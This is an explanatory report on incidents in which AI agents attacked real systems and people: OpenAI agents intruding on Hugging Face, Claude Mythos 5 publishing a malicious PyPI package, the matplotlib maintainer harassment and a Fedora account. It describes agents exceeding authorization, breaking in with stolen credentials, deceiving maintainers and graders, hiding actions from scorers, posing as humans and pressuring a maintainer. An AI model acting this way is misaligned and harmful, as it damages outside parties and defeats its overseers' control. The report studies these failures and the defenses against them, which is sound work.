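Some agents read the board and left. One noted that others were gaining control of Hugging Face's servers, called this "clearly unethical" and decided not to join. Another kept using stolen credentials but refrained from rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive actions to stop a transfer of private data.

The agents also rejected a plan to approach a person. One of them had found email credentials in a sandbox that the agents had broken into, and it considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might be social engineering, so it asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the plan on those grounds, and the first agent dropped it.

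Agent 38148c, which vetoed the email, had found the leaked credentials and opened the way into the dataset server. It objected to contacting a stranger even though it was taking part in a much larger intrusion. The exchange shows that an agent could start on a peer's GO or stop at a peer's objection, regardless of what OpenAI had authorized.

Other agents were less careful to avoid deceiving people. Some applied for access to private datasets, and a few of these requests succeeded. One agent chose a stolen account for its application because it looked well established and so more likely to be approved. An owner who approved such a request would be a confused deputy in the full sense, because they would be wrong about who was asking. Another agent opened a draft pull request in a private Hugging Face repository and described malicious code as temporary diagnostics.

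Wijk and colleagues conclude that ethical concerns only rarely limited what the agents did. Some agents did refuse, however. Most of the agents were copies of one model in similar circumstances, so the model could recognize the problem and act on it, but did so unreliably.

### Leaked credentials and direct break-ins

The agents carried out much of the attack without getting anyone else to act for them. The 14 credentials that 38148c found in a public dataset belonged to Hugging Face users, and all had permission to write to the platform. The agents used these credentials directly. They also ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took more credentials from those machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they went from running code in one place to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

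| Step | Who or what acted for the agents | Fit with the confused deputy |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the internet | OpenAI's package service | Close, though the agents exploited flaws |
| Extracting data from the dataset server | Hugging Face's server | Close, though the agents exploited a flaw |
| Applying for datasets from a stolen account | Any owner who approved | Close |
| Running code from the draft pull request | Hugging Face's build pipeline | Partial, because a stolen key gave access to the repository |
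| Experiments that put volunteers' runs at risk | Other agents | Partial, because the volunteers knew the risk |
| Continuing the attack after "GO" | Another agent | Partial, because neither agent had the right |
| Using leaked credentials | Nobody | None |
| Running commands on Hugging Face's servers | Nobody | None |

The two kinds of attack depended on each other. The agents first got online through the package service, and the leaked credentials would have been of little use to them without internet access. Internet access alone would not have let them into Hugging Face's private systems. Because the attack started with a deputy but did most of its damage through stolen credentials, a defender who considered only one of these would have missed part of it.

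Early on July 12, at the height of the attack, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. Nobody had deliberately stopped them, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why it happened. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents only on July 20, although one of its teams had noticed activity in late May on an earlier message board.

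### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior partly to tasks they could not solve. Its models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198, since agents that could solve their tasks had little reason to look for help.

ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI's figure is lower, at 22%, perhaps because a model can sometimes produce the right flag by another route. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. Stuck agents keep working after successful ones finish, so the 93% probably reflects extra time as well as the difficulty of the tasks.

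Some of this behavior developed in training. In a training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings for shortcuts and that training sometimes rewarded this. Serious cases of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also became more common. OpenAI believes this habit grew out of legitimate exercises in which agents work together. On the board, agents also took up one another's goals, and some stopped asking whether the work helped with their own tasks.

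The instructions mattered too. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's public products. Similarly, when Mythos 5's attack on the maintainer was replayed with an explicit prohibition, the prohibition stopped the attack in most runs.

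OpenAI's technical report calls these experiments preliminary. The instructions and the software changed at the same time, so the instructions may account for only part of the drop in attacks. Even a drop of more than 100-fold could leave some attacks when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, and one success on a shared board can spread to hundreds of other agents. It is also unclear whether the instructions would still work after days of messages from peers urging an agent on.

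In July, the agents did have instructions from ExploitGym to use only the specified vulnerability, with a warning that they would fail if they did anything else. Many tried to hide what they had done from the scorer, which suggests they treated the rule more as a fact about grading than as a limit on their conduct. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, so outsiders cannot judge how clearly it ruled out attacks on other companies.

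### The limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could study, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all their evidence dates from July 7 or later. They worked from seven agreed questions, which did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The researchers also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

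OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It limited the researchers to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say they note any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free computing credits from the company.

Critics have objected that this should not be called an independent investigation. The company under scrutiny set the dates, supplied the data and could delete passages, and the investigators need its goodwill to get access again. Wijk and colleagues partly agree. They write that their decisions about drafting and redaction were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings.

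The objection applies more to what the investigation left out than to what it found. The findings are unflattering to OpenAI, and the company twice invited the researchers back to see more. Its first selections of transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and the final set covered a little over 90% of activity on the board. But the two published accounts confirm each other less than they might seem to, because both rely on the company's records and OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its own report.

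The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Its summary of the disguised pull request at Hugging Face did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behavior sound too worrying, because the agent had obtained approval from the message board.

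## Registries, scanners and build pipelines that ran an agent's code

OpenAI's internal package service supplied code packages, as public services do for most software projects. Programmers build much of a program from packages, which are pieces of code that other people have written and published. Automated services fetch, check and update these packages, usually without a person approving each action. An agent that publishes a package can therefore get its code to run on machines it has never contacted.

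### Four services that handle strangers' code

| Service | What it does | Why it handles strangers' code | Authority it may hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package registry | Stores packages and supplies them on request | Anyone with an account can publish | Other machines install what it supplies |
| Build pipeline | Fetches, tests and releases a project's code | Testing means running the code and its packages | Network access, and sometimes keys for signing or publishing |
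| Dependency updater | Looks for new package versions and proposes them to projects | It may have to run setup code to learn what else a package needs | Access to the project's code, and often to the network |
| Security scanner | Installs new packages to see whether they misbehave | Some malicious code reveals itself only when it runs | Network access, plus any credentials its operator leaves within reach |

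A registry mostly stores and distributes code, while the other three services may run it. A pipeline that publishes software needs a publishing credential, which is ambient authority of the kind Hardy's compiler had. Unless engineers separate the credential from the rest of the job, any package the job installs can use it too.

These services can spread an attack quickly. On March 31, 2026, someone uploaded a malicious version of Axios, a popular package, to the registry npm. Five minutes later, Dependabot, GitHub's dependency updater, was proposing the new version to projects, according to Intelligibberish (2026). At least 895 public repositories upgraded to it. Projects merged 95 of the resulting pull requests into their main code, and bots made 50 of those merges with no human review. Microsoft attributed the attack to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group, so people were behind it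 and used automated services to spread it.

### The package that Mythos 5 published

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which a model did the publishing. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior. In one, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where the model could look, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

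Mythos 5 found that the company's setup instructions for new developers included installing a package from PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, but the package did not exist. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company's systems to install it.

The agent reached the real internet at about its 30th action and had adopted the plan by about its 70th, but it didn't publish the package until about its 1,400th. It spent most of the time in between trying to get a PyPI account, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Anthropic thinks a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer an exercise.

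The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes they were all scanners run by security vendors. One scanner exposed its credentials to the package's code, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that vendor's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package.

Mythos 5 had prepared a package for a fictional company, but the registry offered it to everyone, including a real vendor that the model had no information about. An agent that uses a registry in this way doesn't choose who runs its code, and it may not find out who they are until their machines run it.

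The scanners' operators wanted them to run unfamiliar packages, so it was reasonable to install this one. The mistake was leaving credentials where unfamiliar code could read them, which the vendor would not knowingly have allowed. Much like the attack on Hugging Face, the episode began with a scanner acting as Mythos 5's deputy and became credential theft when Mythos 5 used the credentials itself.

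### Biased reasoning and recklessness

In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they had no internet access, and it thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In September, after a longer study, it withdrew that reading and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

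Anthropic now identifies two failures: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

To measure the bias, Anthropic showed the tool outputs Mythos 5 had received, one at a time, to separate instances of the same model. Those instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, so the model could recognize the evidence. During the run, however, Mythos 5 had clearly judged only about 1% that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the rest were real.

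Mythos 5 reasoned early on that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. One of its reasons was that the date was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues also found this argument in their study of the attack on the maintainer.

Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged in as many as 88% of its answers that they might. That figure had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%, which suggests that something besides the evidence was affecting the model's answers.

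The evidence for recklessness comes from simulations. Anthropic took the point where Mythos 5 was about to adopt its plan, changed what the model had just seen, and let it continue. When the signs of a real system were stronger, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45%.

An unambiguous statement in a tool's output that the host was on the public internet worked better. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it. In AISI's replays, by contrast, Mythos 5 kept attacking the maintainer despite 16 clarifications.

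Timing may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's statement came immediately before a decision, whereas AISI put its clarifications in a summary of an attack already under way. Another Anthropic experiment supports this explanation. A user message restricting the model to the systems named in its task stopped it 90% of the time when the message came last, but 40% of the time when three turns of the model's own activity followed the message. A rule given at the start of a long task may therefore be much less effective by the time the model needs to follow it.

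Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them the tools detected a signal that the environment was real. The tools' output can be made up, so Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express.

Even while misbehaving, Mythos 5 pursued only the exercise. Anthropic found no coordination with other agents and no attempt to hide from its overseers what the model had done, although a malicious package does deceive whoever installs it. The agent in AISI's test went further and altered its earlier activity after someone challenged it.

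### What stopped the other models

Anthropic's assessment covers three more incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside systems without getting a person, service or other agent to act for them. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic replayed the run, more evidence that the company was real did not change the model's behavior. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and in most of the remaining cases it read information but changed nothing. A more forceful note from the operator cut the share to zero.

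An internal research model stopped on its own when it recognized a real company's name. This may have been luck, because it backed off in only 5.5% of replays from that point. In another experiment, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up within four turns every time its target disappeared. During the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to abandon its task, but the command to quit didn't work. Providing a reliable way to quit looks like a simple precaution for any task that may turn out to be impossible.

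Anthropic found no single cause in training. Biased reasoning has become less common in its newer models, and adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it further. The company had not been tracking the problem closely before these incidents, so the improvement was largely a side effect of other changes.

### The replication

To see how common the behavior was, Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the stated scope. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

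| Model | Any severely harmful action, Anthropic's test | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Mythos 5 stands out in both tests, but their results differ greatly for the two newest models in the table. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, and the automated auditor that ran its scenarios tried to provoke misbehavior. The ranking is therefore more informative than the percentages. Neither test measures how often a model would do these things in ordinary use.

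In every harmful run, the model also expressed a belief that something around it was fake. Mythos 5 called the whole environment fake in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but thought the people or accounts it met were bots or actors. These beliefs are correct in a simulation, so the results are hard to apply to the real internet. But Mythos 5 expressed the same belief when it published a real package, so evaluators can't dismiss a harmful action just because the model called its surroundings simulated.

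### The run that used GitHub's update service

*UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's article for the security company Socket, draws on AISI's technical report to describe a separate run in the test that produced the attack on the maintainer. In this run, Mythos 5 put malicious package information into repositories that Dependabot processed, and Dependabot ran the agent's code in at least 53 containers, which are isolated environments, on GitHub's systems. AISI found no evidence that the code escaped from the containers or that the agent compromised GitHub's underlying infrastructure.

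Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* also reports at least 53 containers, as well as 145 repositories and four GitHub organizations that the agent created during the run. In its shorter public summary, AISI does not describe the Dependabot activity but acknowledges that some of the agents' actions had a limited real-world effect in contained circumstances.

Dependabot is a clear example of a deputy. The agent could not run programs on GitHub's machines, but Dependabot could, and it ran them because the agent had supplied the files. GitHub had isolated the code in containers, so the agent gained little beyond the use of those containers. The registry case was worse because code running in one scanner could reach something valuable.

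GitHub later suspended the account. Gooding also reports that Mythos 5 appealed while posing as a human. If someone at GitHub had believed the appeal and restored the account, a person would have acted as the agent's deputy, as an automated service already had.

At least one model besides Anthropic's has been involved in an incident at a registry. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI notice from September 11 about RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby programming language, as part of their evidence that models from several developers have attacked real targets.

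### Who directed the attacks on build pipelines

The AISI and Anthropic cases count as misalignment because nobody intended the models to attack outsiders. When an attack happens outside a test, someone may have intended it. If an agent breaks into a project because its user told it to, that is human misuse, even if the agent chose the method itself.

A case from early 2026 is hard to classify. An account called hackerbot-claw targeted seven open-source repositories and got its code to run in five of them. One belonged to Trivy, a widely used security scanner. Briefly's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* quotes the account describing itself as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5.

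That description includes the model and its assignment but doesn't identify the operator. If it is accurate, somebody probably set the agent to look for weaknesses in other people's projects, and the agent may have been doing roughly what that person wanted. We would need to see its instructions to know whether it exceeded them. The case is therefore some evidence that agents can attack real pipelines, but little evidence about whether they would do so unasked.

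The Clinejection case concerned Cline, a coding assistant. As the name suggests, it belongs with prompt injection by outsiders. The AI agent was the deputy, acting for someone else, so the case is a warning about agents that trust too easily and should not count as an agent seeking authority. mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026) records an investigator assigning another AI agent to examine Cline's security advisory.

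In March 2026 people directed a campaign that followed a sequence similar to Mythos 5's at PyPI, but on a much larger scale. A group called TeamPCP used credentials stolen through a security scanner to compromise other projects, according to Dream's *How a Security Scanner Took Down the AI Supply Chain*. One was LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models, with about 95 million downloads a month. By March 24 the security firm Mandiant had reported more than 1,000 affected environments. The campaign gives an idea of the damage an attacker can do by using stolen credentials to publish more malicious packages.

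### Protecting services that must run outside code

A service that runs strangers' code cannot rely on knowing who wrote it or why, so it needs the same precautions against a criminal group as against a misaligned model. The most important precaution is to keep credentials out of any job that runs such code. Mythos 5's package could take credentials from the vendor's scanner only because the scanner held usable ones.

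This worked during the attack on the maintainer, when a suspicious GitHub user ran the agent's code in an isolated container. The agent briefly controlled the container and looked for GitHub credentials, but Chaos Labs reports that it recovered nothing.

Build pipelines are harder to protect because a project eventually has to sign and publish its software. Engineers can split the work so that one job tests unreviewed code without any keys and another handles the release. This matters because a key may be unsafe even if nobody is known to have stolen it. A pipeline that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications ran the malicious Axios version. Developments Today's *OpenAI moves to contain a software supply-chain scare* reports that OpenAI treated the signing certificate as possibly compromised and required updates to the affected applications.

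Isolation limits what hostile code can reach while it runs. It should cover the network as well as the machine, since code with an open connection can send out whatever it finds. Even an approved connection can be a way out, as OpenAI learned from its package service, so engineers have to restrict the traffic each one carries.

A second reviewer can stop a bad dependency update before release, but approval is a weak safeguard unless someone also examines the package, because the update may show the reviewer little more than a new version number. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) advises projects to turn off automatic merging for these updates, which would have required a person to approve the 50 Axios merges that bots made alone. The other 45 merges presumably did involve a person and still went through.

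The reviewer also has to be independent of the contributor, unlike the invented supporters in AISI's test. A project can ensure this by accepting the second approval only from people it has already authorized, no matter how many other accounts support the change.

Waiting before adopting a new version would also help. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within about an hour, so a project that always waited a day would never have installed it. But urgent security fixes would also arrive late unless the project made exceptions for them. Scanners can't wait, because other projects rely on them to find malicious packages during the delay. They have to run the newest and least trusted code before anyone else does, so keeping credentials out of that code's reach matters most for them.

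## Agents seeking maintainers' trust outside tests

Waiting a day before adopting a new version helps only if someone spots malicious code quickly. In 2024, a malicious version of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems use, was public for more than a month before anyone noticed. The attacker who released it had joined the project as a volunteer more than two years earlier and become a maintainer. The campaign began before AI agents could have run it, but it is the standard example of an outsider gaining control of a project by winning a maintainer's trust.

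### How XZ Utils got a second maintainer

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the campaign from public emails and code records. An account named Jia Tan sent its first harmless patch in October 2021. Lasse Collin, the sole maintainer, accepted several more. In April 2022 someone named Jigar Kumar began to complain that Jia Tan's work was waiting too long, although Collin had already accepted four patches. A second stranger, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained part of the project.

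Collin answered in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens sympathized and suggested that he hand over part of it. By the end of the month, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer".

By December 2022 Jia Tan could add code directly, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published a release. In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in. More unknown accounts then urged Debian, a major Linux distribution, to adopt the new version. Andres Freund found the backdoor in late March.

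Kumar's and Ens's email addresses appear nowhere else online, so both people were probably invented, much like the supporters that Mythos 5 made up during AISI's test. Collin made Jia Tan a maintainer, which went further than accepting a bad change because Jia Tan then had a maintainer's permissions and no longer needed Collin as a deputy. The next deputies were the Linux distributions that shipped the new release because they trusted the project.

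Most of Jia Tan's early patches look fine in hindsight. A reviewer who judged them on their merits would have been right to accept them, so a record of good contributions is weak evidence of what a contributor intends to do later.

### An agent with a list of accepted contributions

In early 2026, an agent using the name Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests across 95 projects in two weeks. It also emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database and works for the security company Socket. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) quotes the email, which begins "I'm an autonomous AI agent". As credentials, the agent cited at least six accepted pull requests to OpenClaw, open-source software for running such agents on one's own computer.

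The agent therefore told Lawson that it was an AI and asked to contribute, which would give it far less control than Jia Tan obtained. Socket responded by publicly warning about "reputation farming". It was concerned that agents able to submit so many changes could set up later attacks on important software.

The record seems broad but thin. At least 87 of the 95 projects received only one pull request, whereas Jia Tan spent years on one project with one overstretched maintainer. Few maintainers would share control with a contributor after a single fix, so the list is more likely to impress someone who sees only the total number of projects.

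An operator might want such a list to advertise a service, test an agent or prepare an attack, and the accepted changes could look the same in each case. The evidence best supports the view that the agent was doing what somebody set it up to do. Socket warned about what others could do with the same method, but did not suggest that this agent had exceeded its instructions.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

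In February 2026 an agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a person to take part in any new contribution and to show that they understand it. Willison notes that the task was also labeled "Good first issue". Matplotlib keeps such tasks for newcomers, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing this one up than the change itself would have taken him.

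The agent responded by publicly attacking Shambaugh. According to Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), within about two hours of submitting the code, the agent had researched his past work, published a post about him and linked to it from the closed pull request. The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included invented details. The agent listed a possible appeal to matplotlib's other maintainers among its next steps.

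The agent was open about being an AI, since its whole complaint was that Shambaugh had rejected it for being one. It wanted him or his colleagues to accept the code, but they did not. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile. The agent apologized and kept submitting changes to other projects.

Shambaugh knew who was asking and why, so if he had given in, he would have acted under pressure rather than in confusion. A colleague who read only the agent's post and overruled him would have been closer to a confused deputy. This was plausible, because about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had gone straight to its post.

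### The Fedora account

The agent in the third case did get a maintainer to accept its code. On May 27, 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, wrote to contributor Nathan Giovannini about his account's behavior. The account had assigned itself dozens of bug reports for software Giovannini did not maintain, and had closed others with comments that Williamson recognized as AI-written. It had also submitted incorrect fixes and answered objections with justifications that "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

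That maintainer worked on Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. The agent presented the change as a fix for failed installations, but the change preserved a startup option that seemed unrelated to the bug, according to *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026). The Anaconda team reversed it, but by then two related changes had already been released in version 45.5, according to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*. *An AI agent submitted code to Fedora* (2026) dates that release to May 26 and the corrected one to June 2.

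The agent's account had permission to reassign and close bug reports, so it could do that without help. To change Anaconda, the agent needed the maintainer, who saw a problem and objected but was eventually worn down by a stream of plausible technical replies. Kumar and Ens had worn Collin down in a similar way with complaints about delay. An agent can produce such technical replies with almost no effort.

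The account apparently never disclosed that an AI was writing for it, and Williamson had to infer this from the text. Another Fedora developer, Kevin Fenzi, removed the account from its groups, which took away its power over bug reports. Williamson searched the account's history for other damage and warned the other projects it had approached.

### Telling an autonomous agent from a directed one

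When an agent misbehaves in a test, investigators can read its instructions and much of its reasoning. Outside tests, a maintainer sees only the agent's pull requests and comments, and when they appeared. The instructions and any record of the reasoning are on a stranger's computer, if the stranger saved them.

The matplotlib case has the best evidence because the operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh published the operator's statement along with the file that defined the agent's personality. The operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

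Shambaugh weighed three explanations.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attacked him without instruction or approval | 75% | It worked day and night for 59 hours, and the personality file fits the tone of the post | Nobody can verify the operator's statement or the file |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator could send messages throughout and stayed silent for six days | The agent apologized and attacked nobody else |
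| A person posed as an AI | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before | The research and writing appeared too fast for a person |

The low odds on the last explanation are reasonable here, but people do pose as agents. Shambaugh cites an estimate by Tsinghua University researchers that humans produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and describes much of Moltbook as people pretending to be interesting AIs.

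The choice between the other two is harder. Shambaugh found that the agent published its attack eight hours into the 59-hour stretch. Nobody could have typed for that long without sleep, so software was doing the work, but a person could still have sent the instruction to attack in a moment. If the agent's timeline is right, the operator would have had to notice the rejection and order a response within about two hours, which is possible for someone who was exchanging short messages with it.

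The personality file doesn't settle the matter either, because it could have come from a combative operator or from an agent that drifted on its own. The spelling mistake in "Your a scientific programming God!" suggests that a person wrote that line. But the agent could also edit the file, and the operator did not know when another line, "Don't stand down", appeared. No single company's records would be complete, because the operator had switched between models from several companies to keep any one of them from seeing everything the agent did.

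Even so, the evidence favors the view that the agent chose the attack itself and that its operator was careless. That makes the agent misaligned, but only in a limited sense. The operator wanted bug fixes, and the file's "only real rule" began "Don't be an asshole". But the operator had also given the agent a belligerent character and told it to handle people without asking, so an attack on someone who said no was foreseeable.

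Shambaugh argues that the degree of autonomy matters little to the rest of us, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous whoever starts it. He is right that it makes little difference to the victims, but the remedies differ. If a person gave the order, we mainly need a way to trace and punish that person. If nobody did, developers also have to train models not to retaliate when someone refuses them.

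The Fedora case is less clear. Giovannini told Williamson that someone had stolen his credentials. A public reply signed Giovannini (2026) gave a code word, "NATCIOS", to mark anything he had personally checked, and named a GitHub account as his official one. Williamson pointed out that the account was an hour old and that the recent messages didn't read like Giovannini's earlier ones. Since the reply itself may not have come from Giovannini, the code word couldn't prove who sent later messages.

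The account has a genuine history going back to at least 2016. If it was stolen, a person broke into it and ran an agent through it, and may also have written some of the messages about the intrusion. Otherwise, the owner may have run the agent and then denied it. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* traces the suspicious activity back to April 7 but does not establish a motive.

Williamson found nothing outright malicious, and the agent's conduct looks more like clumsy automation than a skilled attack. Someone trying to gain trust quietly would probably not have claimed dozens of bug reports in public. But Williamson also linked the agent to a second GitHub account, which had proposed a change to software that grants extra privileges to a desktop's administration tools. After the XZ Utils backdoor, maintainers have reason to worry about an unexplained contributor to such software,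 even if the change is harmless. At most, the evidence supports a badly supervised agent with an unknown operator. Nothing shows that it acted against that operator's wishes, so the case provides little evidence about misalignment.

### New rules and their costs

Projects were already short of reviewers. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes volunteers flooded with AI-written security reports that lack specific details. Tim Hoffmann, a matplotlib developer quoted in Fuqua's *Agentic Smack Down*, described the underlying problem: "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code." Matplotlib still accepts AI-assisted work if a person understands it and takes responsibility for it.

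Fedora's rules are similar. In October 2025 its council approved a policy that holds the human contributor accountable and, according to LWN's *Fedora Council approves AI-assisted contributions policy* (2025), requires contributors to disclose AI tools when a significant part of the work comes from one unchanged. It's FOSS argues that the policy could not apply to a stolen account. Theft is unproven, but even without it, a disclosure rule works only on contributors who obey it. Matplotlib turned away an agent that openly called itself an AI, while an Anaconda maintainer accepted a wrong fix from an account that apparently hid that it was one.

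Some maintainers want to go further. The Context (2026) describes one who would forbid anything made with AI help, including automated style checks and summaries, and then talk with each contributor long enough to see whether they could defend their patch. The Anaconda maintainer in effect gave the agent such an interview, and the agent passed. Asking for a test that failed without the patch and succeeded with it would probably have revealed more, since the patch seemed unrelated to the bug.

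A total ban would also exclude useful work. *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) is a Perl maintainer's account of using AI to produce 575 pull requests and 58 releases, which fixed memory leaks and closed security holes. The maintainer reviewed every change, published an AI policy and dealt with missed faults within days. The maintainer's rate was about 27 pull requests a day, nearly four times Kai Gritun's, so a simple cap on volume would have restricted the accountable person more than the anonymous agent.

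That maintainer had been responsible for the same software for years, a history that newcomers lack. The more projects rely on reputation, the harder it is for an honest beginner to start. Matplotlib reserves easy tasks for people, which keeps one route open to human beginners. GitHub also lets projects turn off pull requests entirely, an option that *AI Agents Are Destroying Open Source* (2026) dates to February 13. Doing so closes that route to both people and agents.

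Other projects accept that agents will contribute, and try to manage those agents. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes how AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, writes instructions for visiting agents and uses eight agents of its own to review a pull request. The eight-agent review is so expensive that the project now runs it only on very small or very large changes.

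Fedora's developers returned to a debate left over from the XZ Utils attack, about whether to require two-factor authentication. After that attack, the project had recommended it for contributors with broad access but had not required it. One developer, Michael Catanzaro, said he uses it everywhere except Fedora, where it interferes with another part of the login system. Requiring it would make accounts harder to steal but would somewhat inconvenience people like him. It would not have affected Rathbun or Kai Gritun, which used their own accounts.

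## Experiments on how AI changes what people do and approve

An Anaconda maintainer gave in to an agent's arguments in 2026, while matplotlib's maintainers held firm against another agent's public attack. We can't infer from single cases like these how often people give in, partly because nobody writes about the agents that maintainers quietly turn down. Experiments can measure this rate, but many measure something else. An AI can change what a person believes, prompt them to act, or get approval from someone with authority, and an AI that is good at one may not be good at the others.

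The largest experiments are about beliefs, and the evidence about approvals is much more limited. A voter whose view of a housing policy shifts after a chat with an AI has not used any authority on the AI's behalf. A person who signs a petition or installs a program has done something that the AI could not do in that person's name. An approval can give an AI much more, because the approver uses authority that an employer or a project has entrusted to them.

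### Persuading people in short conversations

AISI's Human Influence team studies what AI can get people to believe and do. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that the team has run dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes one of these projects, which had more than 76,000 participants and tested 19 models on over 700 political issues. It measured participants' attitudes but not their actions.

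Researchers from AISI and several universities compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

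To encourage effort, the researchers gave prizes of up to £1,000 to the best human persuaders in most groups. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited lay people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
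| Lay people who did best in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Much of the AI's advantage came from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent two sessions practicing against it.

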